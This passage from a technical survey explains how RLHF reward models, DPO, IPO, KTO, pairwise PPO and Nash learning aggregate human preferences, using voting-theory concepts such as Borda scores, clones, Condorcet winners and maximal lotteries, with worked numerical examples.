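In the five-annotator example, nobody ranks C first, but removing it makes the fitted reward put A above B, because three of the five annotators prefer A to B. Borda's rule violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the group's ranking of A and B depends on how people rank C.

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) is also the name of an assumption about individual choice, that other options do not affect a person's odds of choosing A over B. The red and blue buses contradicted this assumption. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show that violations of it can reverse a reward model's ranking.

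Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and each person is indifferent between answers of the kind they like. Annotators see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, and pick a favourite. The two popular answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If annotators instead see one answer of each kind, the popular kind scores higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

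This reversal requires at least three answers per question and annotators who choose only their favourite. Let ζ be the share of popular answers among those the model writes, and k the number shown at once. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training favours the wrong kind whenever the fraction of people who like the popular kind is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k)

When people compare two answers at a time, the threshold F is always one half, so the majority's favourite wins. With four answers and ζ = 0.8, F is 0.66, so a kind of answer that 60% of people like loses. The threshold is higher when the model is already better at writing what most people want. The same theorem holds for DPO.

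They also tested this with a real reward model and one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Annotators simulated by GPT-4, with instructions to favour brevity or detail, chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted these choices with about 70% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 50% when the answers came in sets of one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Because the annotators were simulated and the uneven mix was deliberate, the experiment shows that the failure can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

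InstructGPT's pipeline avoids this error because its contractors' full rankings would show that 60% of people prefer each popular answer to the other kind.

Xu and colleagues found that some methods fail even with pairs. These methods treat the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward, so the probabilities of all the ways to phrase an idea add up, which favours ideas with many phrasings. In their example, 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 phrasings to one with 100, but the trained model expresses the preferred idea 13% of the time. The researchers expect such methods to favour longer answers because they allow more phrasings.

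### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions can affect a Borda score. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 75% prefer B to C. Adding up each answer's win rates gives A a Borda score of 1.2 and B a score of 1.15, so A comes first. Now add a paraphrase of C that people treat just like the original. A's score rises to 1.8 and B's to 1.9, so B comes first, although nobody's opinion has changed.

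Voting theorists call such duplicates clones. Procaccia and colleagues require a reward-learning method to be robust to approximate clones, meaning that when an added answer is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly equal rewards and all other rewards should barely change. They prove that the standard fit fails this test even when the data reflect the population's preferences exactly.

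Their fix weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In an illustration where the space is a square, answers at three corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the last answer is added, the pair have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, which add up to close to the original 0.375, and the other two weights hardly change. The resulting reward ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones if people's rewards change smoothly with distance in the space.

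In their case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest average reward to descriptions that featured romance, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, it gave the highest to descriptions that featured art. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times. Procaccia and colleagues designed the case to show the problem and do not claim that the problem is common. Their theory also needs many comparisons of every pair of answers, but in practice a pair often gets only one.

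The method needs a measure of distance between answers, usually taken from another model's numerical representation of the text. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point might count as clones under such a measure, although one could kill the patient. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of deciding when two answers count as close.

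### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone ranks one answer above another, Borda's rule does too. Real reward models can lose even this guarantee because they compute all scores from shared parameters, so a change that corrects one comparison affects others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that add up an answer's features with fixed weights. A simple case shows what can go wrong. Let the features be length and accuracy. Everyone likes accuracy a little, but 60% of people strongly prefer longer answers and 40% strongly prefer shorter ones. The data contain three prompts with two answers each:

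- On the first prompt, one answer is longer by 1 unit and equally accurate. It wins 60% of the time.
- On the second, one answer is longer by 2 units and more accurate by 1. It also wins 60% of the time, since length decides the matter for everyone.
- On the third, the answers are equally long and one is more accurate by 0.01. It wins every time.

Fitting the first prompt requires a weight on length of about 0.41, the score gap that corresponds to 60%. With that weight, length alone would produce a gap of 0.81 on the second prompt, which is too high, and the model can lower it only by giving accuracy a negative weight. The third prompt favors a positive weight on accuracy, but its answers differ so little in accuracy that it has little effect on the fit. With equal numbers of comparisons for each prompt, the best fit gives length a weight of 0.36 and accuracy a weight of −0.30. The model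 then scores the more accurate answer on the third prompt lower, even though every annotator prefers it.

Ge and colleagues prove that such cases exist for the Bradley–Terry loss and for a broad family of other convex losses, so switching to another loss in that family would not help. Replacing each set of votes with the majority's choice would not help either, because they show that any linear rule of this kind that uses only the winner of each majority contest must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a version of Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, restricted to rankings that respect every unanimous preference.

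These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often they arise. A weighted sum of fixed features describes a reward model that trains only its last layer. Developers often train the whole network, which can then learn new features and has more ways to fit all the comparisons at once. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the result to richer reward models. However, a unanimous preference about a clear difference should be among the easiest things for a large network to learn.

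### When RLHF does follow the majority

Xiao and colleagues propose that RLHF succeeds despite violating so many reasonable requirements because of how developers collect data. Paying two people to judge the same pair of answers to a prompt would double the cost, so usually only one does. The researchers therefore assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair. Every recorded choice probability is then 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score depends only on how many opponents it beats. They prove that, under this assumption, the reward model always puts a Condorcet winner (an answer that beats all the others) first, and that if the majority preferences form a complete ranking, the model reproduces it.

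The assumption of one labeller per pair is realistic for many datasets. Requiring a label for every pair fits InstructGPT's rankings, but not datasets where each answer appears in only one pair. The theorem's use of "majority" is a weaker point, because with one label per pair the majority is a single person, so the theorem applies to the recorded labels rather than the population they came from.

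In the five-annotator example, if a separately drawn random annotator labels each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. So even when the assumption holds, the population's Condorcet winner comes first less often than B. If one annotator ranks all three answers, as in the InstructGPT pipeline, A comes first 60% of the time, which is the chance of drawing one of the three people who prefer it.

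The theorem also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model shares parameters across tens of thousands of prompts, and it cannot memorise every label if it is to predict new ones. Where many prompts raise the same disagreement, its scores average over the people who labelled them. The choice probabilities then become fractional again, and the model again tends to follow Borda's rule. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that people agree on many comparisons, in which case most reasonable voting rules give the same result.

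Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majority criteria "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This implements Copeland's rule. In the five-annotator example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. If everyone's full ranking is available and each answer's score can be set independently, the method also respects unanimous preferences and ranks an answer first whenever more than half of people do. However, it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

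### The case for compromise

All of these majority criteria imply that A should win in the five-annotator example, but there is a reasonable case for B, because two annotators rank A last while everyone ranks B first or second. If each step in a person's ranking is worth one unit of utility, the Borda points equal the total utilities, and B has the most. The steps may not be equal, but comparisons alone can't show whether they are. The economist Eric Maskin defended Borda's rule in 2025, partly because it responds to how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which can be roughly judged by how many options they rank between the two.

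Critics object that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason, alongside deliberate safety training, why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". The suggestion fits the theorem, but testing it would require comparing models trained on the same labels under different voting rules.

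Neither rule is right for every question. A policy that always chooses the least objectionable joke will be dull. On a divisive moral question, though, a broadly acceptable answer may be better than one that 60% of people like and 40% find offensive. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already reduce several labels to a majority vote and treat the minority's labels as noise. Doing so replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's.

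## Training directly on comparisons: DPO, IPO and KTO

Many of these errors arise because a reward model puts everyone's choices on one scale. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method for training without a separate reward model, still uses one scale because it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and gets the scores from the policy itself.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

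π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This equation gives the best policy for a known reward. It can also be solved for the reward that would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

An answer's reward is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that term in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy π:

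DPO loss = − average of log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This formula uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to answers already in the dataset. Training needs only those two networks, compared with four for PPO, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers.

Suppose training doubles the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing one, which quadruples the odds of the winner over the loser. The policy's implied scores then predict that people choose the winner 80% of the time at β = 1, but only 53% of the time at β = 0.1. The RLHF optimum is sensitive to β in the same way.

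Each training step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, although the winner's own probability can fall. The size of the step is proportional to σ(implied score of the loser − implied score of the winner), so pairs whose implied scores are in the wrong order produce the largest steps. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

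### What DPO inherits from RLHF

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality, because for any reward function, some policy implies the same reward up to a constant for each prompt. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to rankings. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that even if people's choices do not follow that model, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

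The theorem about Borda scores therefore applies to DPO too. In the example where three annotators rank A above B above C and two rank B above C above A, most annotators prefer A. DPO's optimal policy at β = 0.1 still outputs B about 95% of the time, as RLHF's does.

This equivalence holds for a policy that can assign any probability to any answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise, even with unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot make the first answer more likely without making the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, and the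 first wins 73% of them.

DPO fits those comparisons by raising θ, which makes the best answer the least likely of the three. At β = 10, the probabilities move from one third each to 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Maximising the true reward with the same policy would lower θ. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding extra variables to the loss so that the implied rewards can fit the data without forcing the policy in the wrong direction.

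A real language model has billions of parameters, but it uses the same ones for every prompt, so some conflict of this kind is likely. However, the comparison favors RLHF because it gives RLHF the true rewards. A real reward model also shares its parameters across prompts, and Ge and colleagues showed that this can reverse even a unanimous preference.

DPO also differs from PPO in that its loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both answers start at 10% and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the other to 0.1%, the loss improves. But the model now writes the preferred answer a tenth as often, and most of the lost probability goes to text that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to both DPO and IPO, because they keep the ratio close to its value under the reference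 policy without keeping the whole policy close to the reference. PPO penalizes such drift directly because it estimates the KL penalty on answers the policy has just written.

A lower DPO loss also does not guarantee that people will prefer the model's answers more often. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that optimising the DPO objective does not, in general, optimise the win rate, the share of comparisons that the model's answers win against a competitor's.

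### Why unanimous pairs cause trouble

Azar and colleagues place RLHF and DPO in a larger family of objectives, which they call ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi):

maximise over π: average of Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy π generates the answer y, and a fixed policy μ generates the answer y′ that y is compared with. In practice μ is usually whatever produced the answers in the dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it converts the probability that y is preferred to y′ into a value.

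RLHF and DPO correspond to choosing the log-odds as Ψ, so Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y beating y′ equal r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which is the RLHF objective.

Seen this way, RLHF values an answer's chance of winning on an odd scale. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the answer's value, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. At 100% the value is infinite. If everyone prefers A to B and the data contain no other answers, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is infinite too. The optimal policy then never gives answer B, whatever β is, because no finite KL penalty can offset an infinite gap in reward.

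Other comparisons can limit the gap between two answers' scores. In the five-annotator example, everyone prefers B to C, but the scores stay finite because some annotators prefer C to A and some prefer A to B. Datasets with only one pair of answers per prompt lack these other comparisons.

This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. With a single label per pair, which is the usual practice, every pair looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to this problem than DPO because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Stopping training early helps, but the result then depends on when training stopped as well as on β.

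### IPO

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues set Ψ(q) = q, which leaves win rates untransformed, and call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward, namely an answer's average chance of beating an answer from a fixed policy. Because that reward always lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/β), and the KL penalty always has an effect.

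Like DPO, IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the winner against the loser:

h = log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

IPO loss = average of ( h − 1/(2β) )²

The DPO loss, in the same notation, is the average of −log σ(β · h), which always falls as h grows. The IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1, and rises again beyond it. If 60% of people choose A over B, 60% of the labels pull h towards 5 and 40% pull it towards −5, so the squared loss is lowest at the average, 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.

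The table gives the exact optimum of both methods for two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy.

| People who prefer A | DPO gives A, β = 1 | IPO gives A, β = 1 | DPO gives A, β = 0.1 | IPO gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | over 99.99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

The same β restrains IPO more than DPO because IPO's rewards cover a smaller range, and a developer can adjust for that. No adjustment removes the difference in the bottom row. Raising β to 10 brings IPO down to 51%, close to the reference policy, but leaves DPO at 100%.

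Azar and colleagues confirmed this in small simulations with three answers and one recorded comparison per pair, without training a language model. When the labels formed a consistent ranking, DPO moved all the probability to the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but can still go against the majority. If μ gives every answer the same probability, the average win rate is the Borda score, so IPO ranks answers in the same order as the reward model it replaces. In the five-annotator example at β = 0.1, IPO gives B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%. DPO gives B 95% of the time, so IPO's mistake, if it is one, is milder. IPO replaces an assumption about how people choose with a decision about what to maximise, and anyone who thinks A should win will object to that decision too.

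One of Azar and colleagues' simulations seems to contradict this. They report that, among four answers, DPO favoured one that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two, while IPO favoured one that beats every rival 75% of the time. But the answer IPO favoured has the highest Borda score, so DPO would favour it too if fitted exactly to data with equal numbers of every pair. The difference therefore probably comes from the sample or the training run.

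Because IPO measures win rates against μ, its target depends on which answers are in the data. If the dataset in the five-annotator example contained only A and B, A would come first. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the optimum in terms of the preferences, the sampling policy and the reference policy. When win rates are instead measured against the current policy's own answers, IPO leads to the equilibrium that Nash learning seeks, according to a result cited in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025).

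IPO's fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. At β = 0.1, it raises the winner's odds over the loser by a factor of e^5, or about 148. If the reference policy was 1,000 times more likely to write the losing answer, the trained policy is still more likely to write it even when the loss is zero, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. Ratios of that size are common between whole answers because a text's probability shrinks with every word. IPO's penalty always keeps the policy close to its reference, so the policy also keeps some of the reference's faults.

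### KTO and prospect theory

Comparisons are expensive to collect, but many products already have buttons for approving or disapproving of a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss that uses these approve-or-disapprove labels. The loss is called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss from a reference point z₀, and its value to them is

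(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

The numbers are medians from experiments with money. A gain of $100 is worth about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129, which explains why most people refuse an even bet of $100. Because of the exponent, each additional dollar matters less. The theory also includes a weighting function, because people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events.

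In KTO, the "outcome" is r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the amount by which training has made an answer more likely. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. The value of an answer is

λ_D · σ( β · (r − z₀) ) if the person liked it, and λ_U · σ( β · (z₀ − r) ) if not

Training maximises the average value, so it raises the probability of liked answers by more than that of the policy's typical answer. It does the reverse for disliked answers. Computing z₀ exactly would require new samples, so the implementation estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

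The logistic curve is steepest at the reference point and flat far from it, so examples with very high or very low r barely affect training. A liked answer that remains very improbable may be mislabeled, and it has little effect under KTO. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also neglect examples that are correct but hard to learn.

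Labels on single answers carry some information that comparisons lack. A labeller who prefers A to B may think both answers are excellent or both are useless, and the comparison doesn't record which. But pooling approvals assumes that a thumbs-up means the same thing from a generous user as from a demanding one, while comparisons only require each person to be consistent with themselves.

### What prospect theory can justify

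The KTO loss keeps little of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's power function, which had an exponent of 0.88, with a logistic function because the original was numerically unstable. They left out the weighting function because people do not see a model's probabilities. Loss aversion is optional and off by default, with λ_D and λ_U both equal to 1. For uneven data, they advise giving liked answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that the balance might need to go the other way where avoiding harm matters most.

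The outcome is also different in kind, because a gambler knows how many dollars are at stake, while someone reading an answer doesn't know how much more likely training has made it. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

The KTO paper also proves that DPO and PPO's clipped objective belong to the same family of "human-aware losses", and suggests that this partly explains why those methods work. To belong to the family, a loss needs a reference point and a value function that never decreases, but it doesn't need loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. The definition is so broad that meeting it doesn't show that a loss reflects human psychology.

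Better evidence comes from altering KTO's loss. On a test of school maths problems, removing the reference point lowered a KTO-trained model's score from 53.5% to 49.5%, and giving the value function the shape it has in DPO lowered it to 42.5%. The reference point and the shape of KTO's value function are therefore useful for training. But answers to maths problems are right or wrong regardless of how anyone perceives gains and losses, so the result does not support the psychological explanation.

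Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later restored the weighting function in *Humanline* and proved that PPO's clipping is a special case of a sampling rule derived from it. They too had to assume that people distort probabilities the same way for text as for money, because nobody can measure the distortion over the huge number of texts a model might write.

Training on approvals has a simpler justification. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the task as ordinary classification, in which the policy's implied reward predicts whether a person liked an answer. For any rewards a and b of a liked and a disliked answer to the same prompt,

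−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the classification loss, so reducing the classification loss also lowers the upper bound on the DPO loss. This argument doesn't rely on any theory of how people evaluate gambles.

Their proof requires liked and disliked answers to come from the same mix of prompts, which is unlikely in a real product. If a model writes well but programs badly, most of the liked answers will be to writing prompts and most of the disliked ones to programming prompts. Jung and colleagues correct for this by training a small classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart and using its output to reweight the disliked answers.

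KTO and classification also treat disagreement differently. Suppose a share p of people like an answer. With λ_D = λ_U = 1 and the reference point held fixed, its average value under KTO is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1) · σ( β · (r − z₀) )

This increases with r whenever p is above one half, so minimising the loss pushes the answer's probability ever higher, whether 51% or 99% of people like it. The push stops only when the curve flattens or training ends. KTO therefore behaves like a majority vote on each answer, and a narrow majority can eventually prevail completely. The classification loss, by contrast, is lowest when the predicted approval equals p.

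Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's favouring of the majority as an advantage. If 60% of people prefer A to B and β is 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by about 58, so the trained policy will still produce B more often if the reference policy favoured B more strongly than that. They prove that a KTO update raises A's probability relative to B's. A DPO update that starts from the reference policy does too, but their proof compares DPO's optimum with the direction of a KTO update. Elsewhere they acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

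### Pairwise PPO

Another response keeps reinforcement learning but bases its updates on comparisons between answers. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, identify a mismatch between the reward model and PPO. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a reward model that scores two answers 1 and 0 represents the same preference as one that scores them 101 and 100. PPO's value network has to learn the constant. Until it does, a batch that contains only the worse answer, scored 100, will make that answer much more likely. The InstructGPT team shifted all the rewards by one constant, but this does not remove differences between prompts.

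Pairwise PPO (P3O) has the policy write two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards:

update direction = average of ½ · ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) · ρ₁ · ρ₂ · ∇ log( π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) )

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the probability ratios that PPO clips, but computed for whole answers. The formula follows from the basic policy gradient method, which scales each answer's update by its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the policy's average reward, a second answer's reward can serve as an estimate of it, so the value network is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues then add clipping and a KL penalty.

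DPO and pairwise PPO both raise the odds of the better answer against the worse one, but they weight the update differently. DPO's weight depends on how wrongly the policy orders the pair, while pairwise PPO's depends on how far apart the reward model scores the two answers. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change either method's update.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) extends the idea to larger groups, comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. For answers graded only as right or wrong, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective as a contrast between right answers and wrong ones. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under similar conditions and without clipping, GRPO and DPO updates combine the same pairwise directions with different positive weights.

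Pairwise PPO still trains against a Bradley–Terry reward model, so if that model scores B above A, training will shift the policy towards B. The change makes the optimiser consistent with comparison data but does not alter how human preferences are modelled.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Data needed | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | Bradley–Terry assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
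| PPO-based RLHF | Comparisons or rankings | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Pairwise PPO | Comparisons or rankings | Yes | Yes, without a value network | Kept |
| DPO | Comparisons | No | No | Kept, inside the policy's loss |
| IPO | Comparisons | No | No | Dropped; the goal is the average win rate |
| KTO | Approval or disapproval of single answers | No | No | Dropped; a value function adapted from prospect theory takes its place |
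| Binary classifier optimisation | Approval or disapproval of single answers | No | No | Kept indirectly, through a bound on the DPO loss |

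## Nash learning: training on pairwise preferences without a score

IPO rates an answer by its average chance of beating answers from a fixed policy, so its result depends on the choice of that policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) drops the fixed policy and proposes training towards a policy that no other policy beats on average.

### The preference model and the game

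The method starts with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It doesn't score answers individually, so it can represent any pattern of majority preferences, including a cycle. Developers train it as an ordinary classifier to predict the winner of each recorded comparison. They can start with a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then train it further on human choices.

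To compare two policies, one averages over their answers:

P(π preferred to π′) = average of P(y preferred to y′), where y comes from π and y′ from π′

The goal is the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π: minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a game between two players who each pick a policy. It is zero-sum because one player's gain in win rate is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Because both players have the same options, there is always an equilibrium in which they use the same policy. That policy wins half the time against itself, and since switching can't improve on that, it wins at least half the time against any other policy.

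If there is a Condorcet winner, the solution is always to give that answer. In the five-annotator example, the Condorcet winner is A, whereas RLHF, DPO and IPO all favour B.

Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty, which they charge to both players:

P(π preferred to π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

They prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y preferred to π*) / β ) / Z(x)

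This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, except that the answer's win rate against the policy's own answers replaces the reward. In the five-annotator example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equal probability, the equilibrium policy gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%, while IPO gave A 33% and B 65%. The two methods differ here only in which answers they compare each answer against. IPO counts B's unanimous win over C as heavily as its loss to A, but the Nash policy seldom gives C, so that win hardly matters.

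Munos and colleagues add that maximising reward can conflict with winning comparisons even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. For example, one policy's answers might always score 2, while another's score 10 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 3 against 2, but people would prefer the first policy's answer 62% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether the scores measure how good the answers are or only how often people choose them.

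### The three-way cycle

Nash learning differs most from reward models on the evenly split majority cycle described earlier, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. A reward model gives all three answers the same reward, so changing the policy can't raise its reward, and the KL penalty keeps it where it started. If the reference policy gave C 90% of the time, the optimal policy would too.

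In the game without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons to a policy that always gives C. Every policy loses more than half its comparisons to some other policy, except the one that gives each answer a third of the time. Against that policy, each answer wins half its comparisons on average, because it wins two thirds against one of the other answers, a third against the other and half against itself.

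Real reward models rarely produce exact ties. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes an experiment in which Gemma 2, a small language model, was trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons that formed this cycle and then asked for its favourite colour. With a reward model and PPO, it ended up always answering green, although the comparisons favoured no colour overall. With a Nash method, it named each colour about 33% of the time.

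The answer a reward model ranks first can also depend on which comparisons are missing from its data. As Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model that sees only the first two comparisons will rank A first, and leaving out a different pair will put a different answer first. With enough data, a preference model's estimate for one pair does not depend on how often the other pairs appear. But if nobody has compared A with C, a preference model has to guess the result too, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data its estimates also depend on which answers people compared.

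Mixing answers makes the Nash policy hard to beat, but it doesn't give each group of annotators its share of the answers when the three groups behind the cycle differ in size. If the groups that rank A, B and C first make up 40%, 35% and 25% of annotators, the policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. B appears less often than C even though more people rank it first. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability equals the winning margin between the other two, and C beats A by 60% to 40%, so B gets 20%.

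### Origins in voting theory

Voting theorists now call this solution a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over the candidates that no other set beats by average majority margin. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, long before anyone applied it to language models. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its use in machine learning to a 2015 paper by Miroslav Dudík and colleagues, who called it the von Neumann winner. *Jackpot!* proves that Nash learning without a KL penalty finds a maximal lottery, provided that people with no preference choose either answer equally often. A habit of picking the first answer shown would break this condition, so developers need to randomise the order.

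The connection matters because voting theorists had already worked out the rule's properties. It always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and adding a duplicate of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Suppose the three-way cycle gains a paraphrase of C that everyone treats just like the original. The maximal lottery still gives A and B a third each, and the two versions of C share the remaining third. A reward model that weights all pairs equally would now put B first, because B beats both versions of C.

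In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a probabilistic version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a fair voting rule. Arrow had shown that a rule producing a definite ranking can meet all of his conditions only by making one voter a dictator. Maximal lotteries avoid this result by randomising.

### Nash-MD

When the options are few, a standard linear program finds the equilibrium. A language model can write more answers than anyone could list, so Munos and colleagues propose an iterative method called Nash-MD, after the optimisation technique of mirror descent. With δ for the step size, each round has two steps:

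1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − δβ) · π_ref(y)^(δβ)
2. Favour the answers that beat the mixture: new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp( δ · P(y preferred to m) )

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

One example is the evenly split cycle with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and δ = 1. If the current policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the mixture is slightly more even, at 57%, 21% and 21%. Against the mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. C wins most often because it beats A, the mixture's most common answer. The new policy gives A 57% of the time, B 20% and C 23%.

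Munos and colleagues prove that if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds. The theorem assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for each answer and that every win rate is known exactly, neither of which is possible with a language model.

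For language models, they replace the exact step with reinforcement learning. The current policy writes an answer y, a mixture of the current and reference policies writes a rival y′, and the update follows

∇ log π(y|x) · ( P(y preferred to y′) − ½ − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

Apart from the penalty, this update makes an answer more likely if it has more than an even chance of beating its rival. Subtracting ½ reduces the noise in the update, as the value network does in PPO. Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarisation, but say their experiments are not meant to show that it is better than RLHF.

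### Self-play and the problem of going round in circles

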